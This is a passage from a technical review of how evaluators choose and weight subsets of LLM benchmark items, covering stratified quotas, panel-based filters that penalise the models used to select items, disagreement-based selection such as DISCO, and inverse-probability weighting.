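Recent work on language models mostly stratifies by expected difficulty instead of topic. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which evaluates an agent still under development, estimates each question's difficulty from past runs and sorts the questions into strata of about equal size. It keeps the question closest to each stratum's median difficulty and weights that question by the stratum's share of the benchmark. This guarantees that the subset includes easy and hard questions, but it can still leave out a rare topic. The method also requires past results, which random sampling within subjects does not.

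Evaluators can also improve on proportional quotas by giving more items to categories where results vary more. The optimal rule for estimating the overall score, named after Jerzy Neyman, is

n_h ∝ N_h × S_h

where S_h is the standard deviation of the model's item scores in the category. If a model gets every item in a category right, one item is enough to establish its score there, however large the category. In the example with 100 items, Neyman's rule gives 94 to the common category and 6 to the rare one. An evaluator who cares only about the overall score therefore has almost no reason to draw extra rare items.

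*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several of these rules. It sorted items into five strata by how much another model's repeated answers to each item varied in meaning, which is a sign of difficulty. Quotas that approximated Neyman's rule did better than equal, proportional and square-root quotas at nearly every budget. Their average squared error was 83.7% of that from random sampling, which would need about 19% more items to match it. This gain is useful but much smaller than the tenfold gain on CIFAR-10.

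Neyman's rule can also reduce accuracy, because the evaluator has to guess S_h before running the model. Fogliato and colleagues found that bad guesses sometimes made the rule less accurate than random sampling. Estimating S_h from a small trial run is risky too, because noise from the trial can make the rule less efficient than a balanced split (Cai and Rafi, 2024, cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, 2026). Proportional quotas with a modest minimum are safer for an evaluator who knows little about how the model will perform.

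There is less evidence on whether quotas by topic improve rankings. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* tested random, proportional and equal selection at matched sizes on several benchmarks. It checked whether five repeated selections ranked models consistently and whether the rankings agreed with the full benchmark. On the most favourable benchmark, only 67% of the configurations using these three methods passed both checks. The paper's own method, which links similar prompts in a graph and picks a set in which no two are linked, passed in 81–87% of cases. This suggests that variety among individual items can matter more than the number taken from each labelled category.

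### How coverage can bias a subset

The most common mistake is to draw a subset for coverage and then report its unweighted average as the benchmark score. In the example above, this turns 78% into 60%. It can also change the ranking of models, as in the earlier example with coding, maths and law.

Equal allocation without weights is legitimate if the evaluator says what the result describes. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) sampled verdicts to check the reliability of automated judges. For each score, it took 135 verdicts, 15 for each of nine models, and spread them evenly over the judge's possible ratings. The paper describes an even split as the standard design when every stratum needs similar precision, and notes that the resulting statistics describe this sample, not the judges' average agreement over the raw output.

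Weighting a subset to restore the benchmark's proportions reproduces the score that other people report, but it is not always an improvement, because the benchmark's own mix of questions may be poor. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that at least 27% relied partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were easy to obtain. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. MMLU has more than ten times as many questions on professional law as on international law, but nobody has shown that professional law is ten times as important. About 100 MMLU questions repeat the text of another, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page.

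Methods that maximise variety among individual items also risk selecting too many defective ones, because a question with garbled text or a wrong answer key may look unlike everything else in the benchmark. Suppose 1% of a benchmark's items are defective, and a strong model answers 95% of the sound items correctly but only 25% of the defective ones. A random subset of 100 items contains one defective item on average, and the model scores about 94%. If maximising variety raises the number of defective items to 20, the score falls to 81%. Differences between models also shrink, because a better model has little advantage on a question with the wrong answer key.

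Wang and colleagues, who measure variety by the neurons that items activate in a model, happen to include a flawed question in their case study. It is the MMLU item least similar to one on market failure, and so the most likely to be chosen next. The question describes an exchange of land for an apartment building, then asks about "the office building". The error may be unrelated to why the item looked different, and one example doesn't show how common the problem is. But a person can read 100 items in an afternoon, so a subset chosen for variety is worth checking this way. Drawing at random within categories carries less risk, because a defective item is no more likely to be drawn than any other item in its category.

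Finally, quotas can protect only the categories that somebody has listed. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, says that HELM's designers selected scenarios for coverage, usefulness and feasibility, and it names gaps that they had yet to fill.

The way the list divides a field matters as well. MMLU treats high school US, European and world history as separate subjects, with 606 questions between them. Under equal allocation, they make up 5.3% of the subset. If MMLU's designers had combined them into one subject, they would make up 1.8%. Category weights mostly solve this problem, because merging or splitting categories then changes the precision of the score but not what it estimates.

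Grouping datasets can also determine which model wins. Perlitz and colleagues give an example with four datasets, in which one model wins on the first two and another wins on the last two, so they are tied. If the benchmark combines the first two datasets into one category, the first model wins one category and loses two.

HELM groups its 40 core datasets into 16 scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues found no evidence that these scenarios correspond to distinct skills, since datasets in the same scenario did not rank models more alike than datasets in different ones. When they treated each dataset as its own category, the chance that the top two models would swap places fell from 22% to 14%. An evaluator with past results can compare rankings in the same way to check any list of categories before using it to set quotas.

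## How choosing items by model results biases scores

For one common method, the panel filter, a short proof supports the EffiEval paper's warning about bias. This method runs a fixed group of models on every candidate item, then keeps or drops each item according to how many of the models solve it. Benchmark designers mostly use it to remove easy items, because a question that nearly every model answers correctly does little to distinguish between models.

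A well-known example is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) first ran eight small open models on MMLU: four versions of Llama-2, two versions of Yi-6B, and one each of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They then dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. *LIME* (2024) describes a similar filter for models that handle images as well as text, which drops items that at least six of ten models solve. One of the selection rules for BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve.

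### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

Li's four-model filter, described earlier, keeps an item if fewer than two of models A to D solve it, so each model's result can affect which items stay. To see how much being in the filter lowers A's score, suppose that an outside model, X, replaces A there. The table gives invented results on eight items, where 1 is a right answer. The last two columns show which items the filter keeps with A and which it keeps with X instead.

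| Item | A | B | C | D | X | Stays if A votes | Stays if X votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

A and X each solve five of the eight items, so they tie on the full set, but whichever model is on the panel scores lower on the items that stay. When A votes, items 3, 5, 6 and 8 stay, and X leads by 50% to 25%. When X votes instead, items 4, 5, 6 and 8 stay, and A leads by 50% to 25%.

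The difference comes entirely from items 3 and 4, the only items that exactly one of B, C and D solves and on which A and X get different results. Counting A's result in the selection keeps item 3, which A fails, and removes item 4, which A solves.

The same reasoning works for any panel. Suppose an outside model u takes the seat of member m. Let e be the number of items that stay only when m votes, and l the number that stay only when u votes. Member m failed all of the first group and solved all of the second. If K items stay when m votes, and m scores r on the items that stay when u votes, then voting costs m

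[e × r + l × (1 − r)]/K

No term in this formula can be negative, so a model's own vote can lower its score but never raise it. In the example, e and l are both 1, r is 0.5 and K is 4, which gives a loss of 0.25, or 25 points.

The result depends on the filter dropping items that many models solve. A filter that dropped items few models solve could only help the models whose results it used. A rule with two cut-offs could help or hurt them. For example, Ndzomga's protocol keeps tasks that 30–70% of past agents solved, so one more success can move a task into or out of that range. The proof also requires the evaluator to score the same answers that were used to filter the items.

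### How large the penalty is

The proof establishes the direction of the penalty but not its size, which Li measured using archived results from BigCodeBench and MMLU. Li drew 100 random panels of each size and applied the published filtering rules. For each member tested, Li replaced it with an outside model and recorded the member's score on the items the rules kept. Li then used the same outside model to replace a different member instead, and took the difference between the tested member's two scores. This comparison removes most of the effect of having a new model on the panel.

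| Benchmark | Panel members | Penalty (points) | Penalty × members |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 | 33 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 | 37 |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 | 52 |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 | 66 |

Larger panels have smaller penalties because each vote decides fewer items. If the number of members that solve an item were spread evenly from none to all, one vote in a panel of n would decide about one item in n. Doubling the panel would then halve the penalty, and the product in the last column would be constant. This is roughly true of BigCodeBench. On MMLU the penalty falls more slowly, and the product rises from 39 with 4 members to 66 with 32 or 64.

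MMLU-Pro's panel has eight members. A penalty of 4 to 6 points is at least as large as the standard error of a random 100-item subset, and unlike sampling error, it always lowers the scores of the same models. Designers don't pick their panels at random, though, so the penalty in a released benchmark could be larger or smaller than in these simulations.

A large panel also gives less protection when it contains several related models. Li repeated the test on MMLU, replacing each member together with the other panel models descended from the same ancestor, such as Llama-2. With 64 members, the penalty rose from 1.03 to about 1.7 points. The increase due to related models did not shrink steadily as panels grew, because a larger random panel also contains more of them.

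### Circular analysis

Scoring models on items chosen using those models' answers is a form of circular analysis. Li takes the term from a 2009 neuroscience paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. Neuroscientists also call the problem double dipping. Any set of results contains some luck, and if a researcher uses the same results to select data and then to measure an effect, that luck ends up in the measurement.

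A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so chance also affects which items a filter keeps. Suppose a model always solves 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. Its expected score is 70%. A filter that keeps whatever the model fails in one run will keep the 200 items the model never solves and about 100 of those it solves half the time.

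On the answers used for filtering, the model scores 0% on these 300 items. In a fresh run, it solves about 50 of them (17%), so 17 points of the loss were due to luck.

A fresh run does not remove the rest of the bias, because this model still finds the 300 items hard. Another model that also averages 70% but has entirely unrelated weaknesses would score about 70% on the same items, 53 points ahead of the first model, without being better overall. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual gap would be much smaller.

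Li's experiment with prompt formats gives a rough idea of how much of the penalty remains when the scored answers weren't used to select the tasks. BigCodeBench presents every task in two formats, Complete (a detailed code comment) and Instruct (a shorter plain-language instruction). Li used the models' Complete answers as votes to select tasks, then scored their Instruct answers. With a panel of eight, the penalty was 1.24 points on the Instruct answers, compared with 4.05 on the Complete answers. Across panel sizes from 4 to 64, and with the formats in either role, about a third of the penalty carried over.

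Luck does not explain all of the two thirds of the penalty that disappeared, since a model may handle one format better than the other. A new run in the same format would therefore probably preserve more than a third of the penalty. Rescoring panel members on fresh answers is still worthwhile, but it doesn't make their scores fully comparable with those of other models.

### Models related to the panel

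If some of the penalty comes from lasting weaknesses, it should also affect models that never voted but share a panel member's weaknesses. Li tested this on seven model lines in BigCodeBench, using two panels of eight models for each line. One panel had four members from the line. The other kept one of those four and replaced the rest with models of similar strength from different lines. Votes came from Complete answers and scores from Instruct answers.

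Non-voting models from the line scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the items chosen by the concentrated panel, relative to unrelated models of similar strength. Li detected the effect in six of the seven lines, all but Mistral. Even in the worst case, it stayed just under one point, which Li had set before the test as the smallest effect that would count as material.

So the harm to relatives is real but small, at least on this benchmark. When the seats were spread over more lines, models from the lines that gained a seat also lost little, at most 0.26 points. Li did not test whether the more varied panel produces a better ranking.

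### What happened with MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro, a released benchmark, can be used to test for this bias. Li found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions appear in MMLU-Pro with the same wording. Archived MMLU results exist for five of the eight panel models, though these are not the answers used to choose the questions. Li compared each of the five with unrelated models whose accuracy across all MMLU questions was similar.

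On the surviving questions, the panel models' scores fell on average 1.68 points more than those of the unrelated models. Li could form 53,130 groups of the same size from a pool of unrelated models, and none had a gap that large. The panel models differed widely, though. Llama-2-13B lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7B lost 2.02, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each. Yi-6B gained 1.06 points, which doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only the answers used in the vote.

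This pattern fits the make-up of the panel, where half the votes came from Llama-2 models. The evidence is weaker for the questions as they appear in MMLU-Pro, with their extra answer options. The gap there was 1.57 points, but about 14% of comparable groups of unrelated models had a gap at least as large.

Li then checked how often two models swap ranks between the full set of questions and the questions that were kept. Li compared this with random subsets of the same size and subject mix. A stricter comparison also matched the questions' estimated difficulty and the distribution of correct answer letters.

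| Models compared | Pairs | Changed order | Random subsets | Matched subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel models and unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | |
| Those scoring at least 30% on surviving questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | |
| Unrelated models only, in the matched test | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 46–63 |
| Llama-2-7B descendants against unrelated models | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 34–44 |

The 261 changes in the first row are far more than random selection produces, but most involve models that scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on all of MMLU scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions. With 6,580 questions, each of those scores has a standard error of about half a point, so chance accounts for much of their order. Among models that reached 30%, changes were no more common than in random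 subsets.

When two models have similar scores, their order can change through noise alone. Li counts a reversal as established only if each model leads on one of the two sets by more than sampling error can explain, after correcting for the number of pairs compared. None of the 2,775 pairs met this standard. When Li added 79 models descended from the panel's members, 36 pairs met it. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

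Li does not claim that the panel caused all of this. The panel's votes are not public, so nobody can reproduce the filter. After the filter ran, experts also checked answers and removed unsuitable questions. If the filter worked on the same 14,042 questions, it accounts for 5,886 of the 7,462 missing questions, which leaves about 1,600 for the expert review and changes of wording. For the stronger unrelated models, the matched subsets were also still up to about two points easier than the surviving questions.

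Still, the expert review is unlikely to explain the Llama-2 results. Reviewers were looking for wrong answers and unsuitable questions, so they had no obvious reason to remove questions that Llama-2 models could solve, whereas the panel filter did remove such questions.

BigCodeBench-Hard provides some evidence to the contrary. Li found that 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order between its 148 tasks and the full 1,140. With random subsets of 148 tasks, between 615 and 975 pairs changed order. No reversal was large enough to count as established. For most pairs of models, the subset's small size probably matters more than how its designers chose the tasks.

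### Filtering with a single adversary

The bias should be strongest when the panel has only one member. Before today's large models, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this case with 18 models and four datasets. Two of the datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The method, adversarial filtering, uses one model as the adversary and removes the items it finds easy:

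1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each with a different random part of the training data.
3. Drop the test items that a large enough share of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until a round removes few items.

Filtering with stronger adversaries left items that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Guessing gives about 33%.

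The ranking of the models also varied with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues think part of this variation is noise, since a few answers can change the order of models whose scores all fall within about ten points. The scores of MMLU-Pro's weakest models were similarly close. But when the adversary and the evaluated model started from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model usually fell several places and never rose, which noise cannot explain.

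Human-written items had the same bias. For the ANLI dataset, people wrote examples to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the examples from those rounds.

Choosing items that models get wrong can also select faulty items. Five people labelled each test item in the two sentence datasets, and they agreed less on the items that remained after filtering with strong adversaries. Some of these items may be difficult but sound, while others are ambiguous or mislabelled.

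Choosing items that models fail can sharply raise the share of items with wrong answer keys. If 2% of a benchmark's items have a wrong key, and a model solves 90% of the sound items but is marked wrong on all the faulty ones, then 17% of the items it fails are faulty. To guard against this, *LIME* used GPT-4V and then human reviewers to check the questions that no model solved.

The 18 models in the study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so we can infer little about current models from the size of these effects. The causes of the effects have not changed, however, and designers still include items because models fail them.

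### Benchmarks built from model failures

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions across more than a hundred subjects. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models. An exact-answer question went forward only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human experts to review.

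In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished benchmark and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are partly by design. They attribute the remaining right answers to randomness in the models' output, the same effect as the 17% in the earlier example. They also warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

The same selection can exaggerate progress. It artificially lowers the scores of the models used to choose the items, but not the score of a later model with different weaknesses. Scores would then rise somewhat from one generation to the next even if the new models were no better. The rise could still be mostly real, but the scores alone cannot show how much.

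Designers also use model failures to build benchmarks of easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture, that strong models sometimes get wrong. They required each initial question to cause at least one error when five models answered it four times each. They added two more models when testing the variants of each question.

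This condition is easy to meet. If all five models have a 95% chance of answering an item correctly each time, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 64%. Kelly and colleagues accept that their benchmark measures performance on tasks selected to expose blind spots, rather than on a fair sample of everyday questions.

*ProactiveBench* (2026) tests whether a model will ask for help when it lacks the information to answer, so it tries to filter out questions that models can answer straight away. It treats an item as leaking its answer if at least 6 of 22 models choose correctly among four candidates on the first turn. But if all 22 models guessed independently at random, at least six would be correct on about 48% of items, so the filter may remove many items that don't leak their answers.

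The paper argues that the filter will not affect future models, because they will all be tested on the same data. That makes comparisons among future models fairer, but the 22 models that voted are still at a disadvantage if their first-turn answers count towards their scores.

The threshold determines which panel members lose most:

| Benchmark | Models on the panel | An item stays if | One model's result decides when |
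|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 8 | At most 4 solve it | Exactly 4 of the other 7 solve it |
| LIME | 10 | At most 5 solve it | Exactly 5 of the other 9 solve it |
| ProactiveBench | 22 | At most 5 solve it | Exactly 5 of the other 21 solve it |
| Humanity's Last Exam (exact-answer questions) | Several | None solves it | None of the others solves it |
| Humanity's First Exam | 5, later 7 | At least one makes an error | None of the others makes an error |

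Humanity's Last Exam keeps an exact-answer question only if every model on its panel fails it, so a model's result is decisive when all the others fail. This probably lowers the strongest model's score most, because it solves the most questions that no other panel model can. Humanity's First Exam keeps an item only if at least one panel model makes an error on it, so a model's result is decisive when all the others answer perfectly. This probably lowers the weakest model's score most, because it makes the most errors that no other model makes.

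Kelly and colleagues largely avoid the own-vote problem in their main results. None of the 18 models in their main ranking was on the panel, and 16 of them were released after data collection ended. Some circularity remains, because the researchers used answers from evaluated models in the quality checks and in deciding which variant of each question to drop.

Five of the panel's models appear only in an appendix, where their accuracy ranges from 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on the panel, scored 87.2%. Its 2.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 may be partly due to the filter.

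Models related to those on the panel could also be at a slight disadvantage. Google and Anthropic models each held three of the seven panel seats and an OpenAI model held one, and all 18 models in the main ranking come from these three companies. The imbalance would tend to favour OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the effect is similar to the 0.66 points that Li measured under a different rule, it explains only a small part of that gap.

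Selecting questions because a model failed them has a stronger effect when writers can try many times. *EuroExec* (2026) describes a benchmark of business decisions. Its question writers revised each question, or the checklist for grading it, until a model's automatic answer no longer met the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one failure in 30 attempts is 96%, even if the revisions make the question no harder. The revisions may well have made the questions harder, but a single failure after so many attempts is poor evidence that they did.

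The risk of collecting faulty items also remains. After checking that people could solve the initial questions, Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of related questions left. They then audited these groups for ambiguous wording or images, wrong answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task, and discarded 115 (46%). Without that audit, many of the apparent model failures would have been faults in the benchmark.

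## The case for choosing items on which models disagree

An item that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank them, because it adds the same amount to every model's total. Removing it changes neither the order of the models nor the gaps between their totals. The same is true of an item that every model fails. If 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are like this, the other 200 determine the whole ranking, and about 80 of the items in a random subset of 100 won't help rank the models.

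There is a serious argument for choosing items on which models disagree, although EffiEval rejects the method as unfair. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) takes this argument furthest, holding that a subset needs questions that models answer differently, even if the questions themselves are not varied. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that only items on which models disagree carry a meaningful signal for ranking them.

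The argument is strongest near the top of a ranking. Many items separate a very small model from a very large one, but few separate the two best. According to *DatBench* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, random subsets can keep the broad order of models while losing the items that distinguish the strongest. Rank correlation can stay high despite this loss because the broad order is unchanged.

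Subsets chosen with ranking in mind can also be very small. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues cut HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 10,000 items to 50, using both the text of items and the way items rank models. They report that 95% of model rankings shifted by no more than 5%.

### How much one answer reveals

Suppose an evaluator picks one of the source models at random and sees its answer to a single item. The answer narrows down which model gave it, and therefore what that model's full-benchmark score is. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the information gained equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of the models' answers:

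JSD = H(average of the models' answers) − average of H(each model's answer)

An answer here is a set of probabilities, one for each option. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when a model gives one option all the probability and 1 bit when it splits the probability evenly between two options.

Rubinstein and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the predictive diversity score (PDS). For each option, take the highest probability that any source model gives it, then add these up. If every model is certain of its answer, the PDS is the number of different answers. (Their main definition divides the sum by the number of options, which makes no difference when comparing items with equally many.) A few cases show how the two measures behave:

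| Source models' answers | H of the average | Average H | JSD | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All certain of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All torn evenly between A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half certain of A, half certain of B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One in 100 certain of B, the rest certain of A | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 2 |

In the second case, every model is unsure but they all agree, so a response doesn't help identify which model gave it. The measures differ in the last two cases, because a single dissenting model raises the PDS as much as an even split does. Rubinstein and colleagues prove bounds that link the measures, but they are very loose. With 100 models and a PDS of 2, the bounds allow any JSD from 0.0003 to 6.7 bits. The case for using the PDS therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

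The proof assumes that each source model is equally likely to be the one answering, that no two have the same score, and that any other randomness in an answer is unrelated to the model. Because no two scores are the same, identifying the model also identifies its score. An item can therefore be informative without showing which models are better. If half the models choose one wrong answer and half choose another, the item provides 1 bit of information, as it would if one of those answers were right. For a new model, whose score is unknown, that bit is useful only if models that answer alike also score alike.

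The result also covers only one item at a time. Two items that split the source models into the same two halves each provide 1 bit of information on their own, but the second adds none once the first is chosen. DISCO keeps the items with the highest individual scores, so it could select many items that split the models the same way. Clustering methods such as Anchor Points guard against this redundancy.

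Disagreement also doesn't guarantee that an item measures ability. Models can split evenly on an item whose IRT discrimination is close to zero, such as an ambiguous question that divides them almost at random. DatBench found that a subset was worse at distinguishing between models when it included items that weaker models tend to get right and stronger models tend to get wrong.

### Separating the predictor from the choice of items

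DISCO predicts a model's full-benchmark score from the probabilities the model gives to the answer options on the chosen items, not from the number of items it gets right. Rubinstein and colleagues join these probabilities into one list, which they call a model signature. Principal component analysis compresses the signature to fewer numbers, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the score from them. The forest is trained on the signatures and known scores of the source models.

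Rubinstein and colleagues tested subsets of 100 items, using language models released after the source models as targets. They also applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with image classifiers in place of language models. Each cell gives the MAE in percentage points, then Spearman's coefficient:

| Benchmark | Random items, plain average | Random items, predictor | Disputed items, predictor |
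|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.45 / 0.916 | 1.81 / 0.933 | 1.07 / 0.987 |
| HellaSwag | 2.85 / 0.839 | 1.36 / 0.938 | 1.01 / 0.984 |
| Winogrande | 3.60 / 0.827 | 1.29 / 0.926 | 1.00 / 0.967 |
| ARC | 2.61 / 0.898 | 1.72 / 0.938 | 1.47 / 0.971 |
| ImageNet | 3.03 / 0.652 | 0.86 / 0.944 | 0.63 / 0.969 |

On MMLU, the predictor reduces error by 1.64 points, and choosing disputed items reduces it by another 0.74. The choice of items matters more for ranking, where it raises the coefficient by 0.054, compared with 0.017 for the predictor. On the other four benchmarks, though, the predictor contributes more than the choice of items to both measures.

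The predictor also has to be good. With linear regression instead of the random forest, the same disputed MMLU items gave a coefficient of only 0.888, lower than the coefficient from averaging scores on random items. With the random forest but no compression, the coefficient was 0.918.

These results come from about 40 target models on MMLU, so the exact figures depend on which models were used. When Rubinstein and colleagues resampled the source and target models five times, the gap between DISCO and random items with a plain average shrank but remained large. Random items did better than before (2.85 points and 0.933), and DISCO did slightly worse (1.25 points and 0.980).

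DISCO also tested taking equal numbers of disputed items from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which lowered the coefficient from 0.987 to 0.978. DISCO's coefficient varied by about 0.006 between the resampled sets of models, so the drop is weak evidence that stratifying by subject does harm. The result does suggest that ranking models on MMLU doesn't require covering every subject. Consistent with this, metabench ranked models well with only 37 subjects.

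Measured disagreement depends on which models are compared. On MMLU, measuring it with all the source models worked less well than measuring it with a random 100 of them. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that this is because near-duplicate models make the answers less varied. The method also needs a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, which rules out tasks such as translation and summarisation. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

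### Scoring the disputed items directly

The DISCO results do not include a test of disputed items scored with a plain average, which is how many evaluators would use a published subset. Spagliardi and colleagues had no access to answer probabilities, so they tested this combination on six safety benchmarks, most of which check whether models refuse harmful requests. They ranked items by the entropy of the share of source models that respond safely, which is highest when that share is 50%, and then scored new models by their plain average on the top items.

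The table shows the average Spearman coefficient over at least 70 random splits of the models, with ten held out as targets each time:

| Benchmark | Subset | Disputed items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
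| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Items on which models disagree did better on three benchmarks and worse on three. The Anthropic Red Team result best supports choosing them. There, 67 of the 77 models respond safely to more than 95% of prompts, so most randomly chosen prompts separate hardly any models.

On SafetyBench, the disputed items ranked models less accurately than the same number of random ones, even when the subset held more than a quarter of the benchmark. Since a shortage of items can't explain this, the plain average on disputed items probably measures something slightly different from the average on all items, and a larger subset doesn't remove that difference.

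### How disagreement can reverse a ranking

An invented benchmark of 1,000 items shows how this can happen. An old model resembles the source models. A new one has different strengths and solves half the items that had defeated all of them:

| Group of items | Number | New model solves | Old model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every source model solves them | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Source models are split | 200 | 100 | 160 |
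| No source model solves them | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Full-benchmark score | 1,000 | 80% | 76% |

On the split items alone, the new model scores 50% and the old one 80%, which reverses their order. Using all 200 split items doesn't correct this. This bias is separate from the own-vote penalty, since it would arise even if the old model had not been used to choose the items.

The opening argument fails for items that no source model solves. These items don't help rank the source models, but they can be very informative about a better model. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models used to estimate them, not intrinsic to the item. Disagreement also depends on the models used to measure it.

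A predictor brings the scores here closer to the true ones but leaves the two models in the wrong order. Every source model solves the same 600 items and fails the same 200, so a source model's full score is 60% plus a fifth of its score on the split items. A predictor that learns this rule gives the old model 76%, which is exactly right. It gives the new model 70%, which is 10 points too low and still places it behind the old model.

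The example is harsher than most real cases. A model that solves half of the hardest items will usually also do well on the items on which models disagree. DISCO may also keep some items that no model solves, because it counts disagreement between wrong answers. But an evaluation should still detect when a new model improves in an unexpected area.

### Drawing items with known chances

The evaluator can favour disputed items without this bias by giving every item some chance of selection and dividing each result by that chance. This is the Horvitz–Thompson weighting described earlier, applied to groups based on model results. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 items at random within the groups, most of them from the split group:

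| Group of items | Items drawn | Chance of selection | Weight | New model solves | Old model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every source model solves them | 20 of 600 | 1/30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Source models are split | 60 of 200 | 3/10 | 3.33 | 30 | 48 |
| No source model solves them | 20 of 200 | 1/10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last two columns show the average outcome. The plain averages, 60% for the new model and 68% for the old one, still have the order wrong. With the weights, the new model's score is

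(30 × 20 + 3.33 × 30 + 10 × 10)/1,000 = 80%

and the old model's is (600 + 160 + 0)/1,000 = 76%.

Results from an actual draw will differ from these figures, with a standard error of 2.4 points for the new model and 0.9 for the old one, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 points for 100 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark. If the two models' results on the split items are unrelated, the old model comes out ahead in about 5% of draws, compared with about 14% under simple random sampling. Using the source models' results has made the comparison more reliable without favouring either model.

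An evaluator who keeps only the most disputed items can't make this correction, because the other 800 have no chance of being selected. Any estimate then depends on an assumption about how the model would have done on them.

For this reason, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend giving every item a known, nonzero chance of selection. They tested the effect of ignoring these chances on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated each response. When they sampled the responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others and didn't account for this in the analysis, their estimate of average satisfaction was wrong. Larger samples narrowed the 95% intervals but didn't remove the error, so the intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. They add that a predictor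 doesn't fix the problem, because its errors on the sampled items may differ from its errors on the rest.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) arrived at the same correction in *Active Testing*, which looks at how to choose test examples for people to label in order to save on labelling rather than on running models. Choosing the examples a model is least sure of makes the model look worse than it is, because these tend to be harder than average. Kossen and colleagues therefore draw examples at random with unequal chances and weight the results to remove the bias.

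Ideally, they would draw each example in proportion to the model's loss on it, a measure of how wrong the model is. Examples with larger losses would get smaller weights, so every draw would give the exact answer. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so a second model, called a surrogate, estimates them. A poor surrogate makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it.

Rubinstein and colleagues set active testing aside because it required running the target model on every item to decide which to label. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, removed that requirement by relying only on the surrogate, which can be much smaller than the target. On text-classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, their method typically cut estimation error by 25–50% compared with random sampling.

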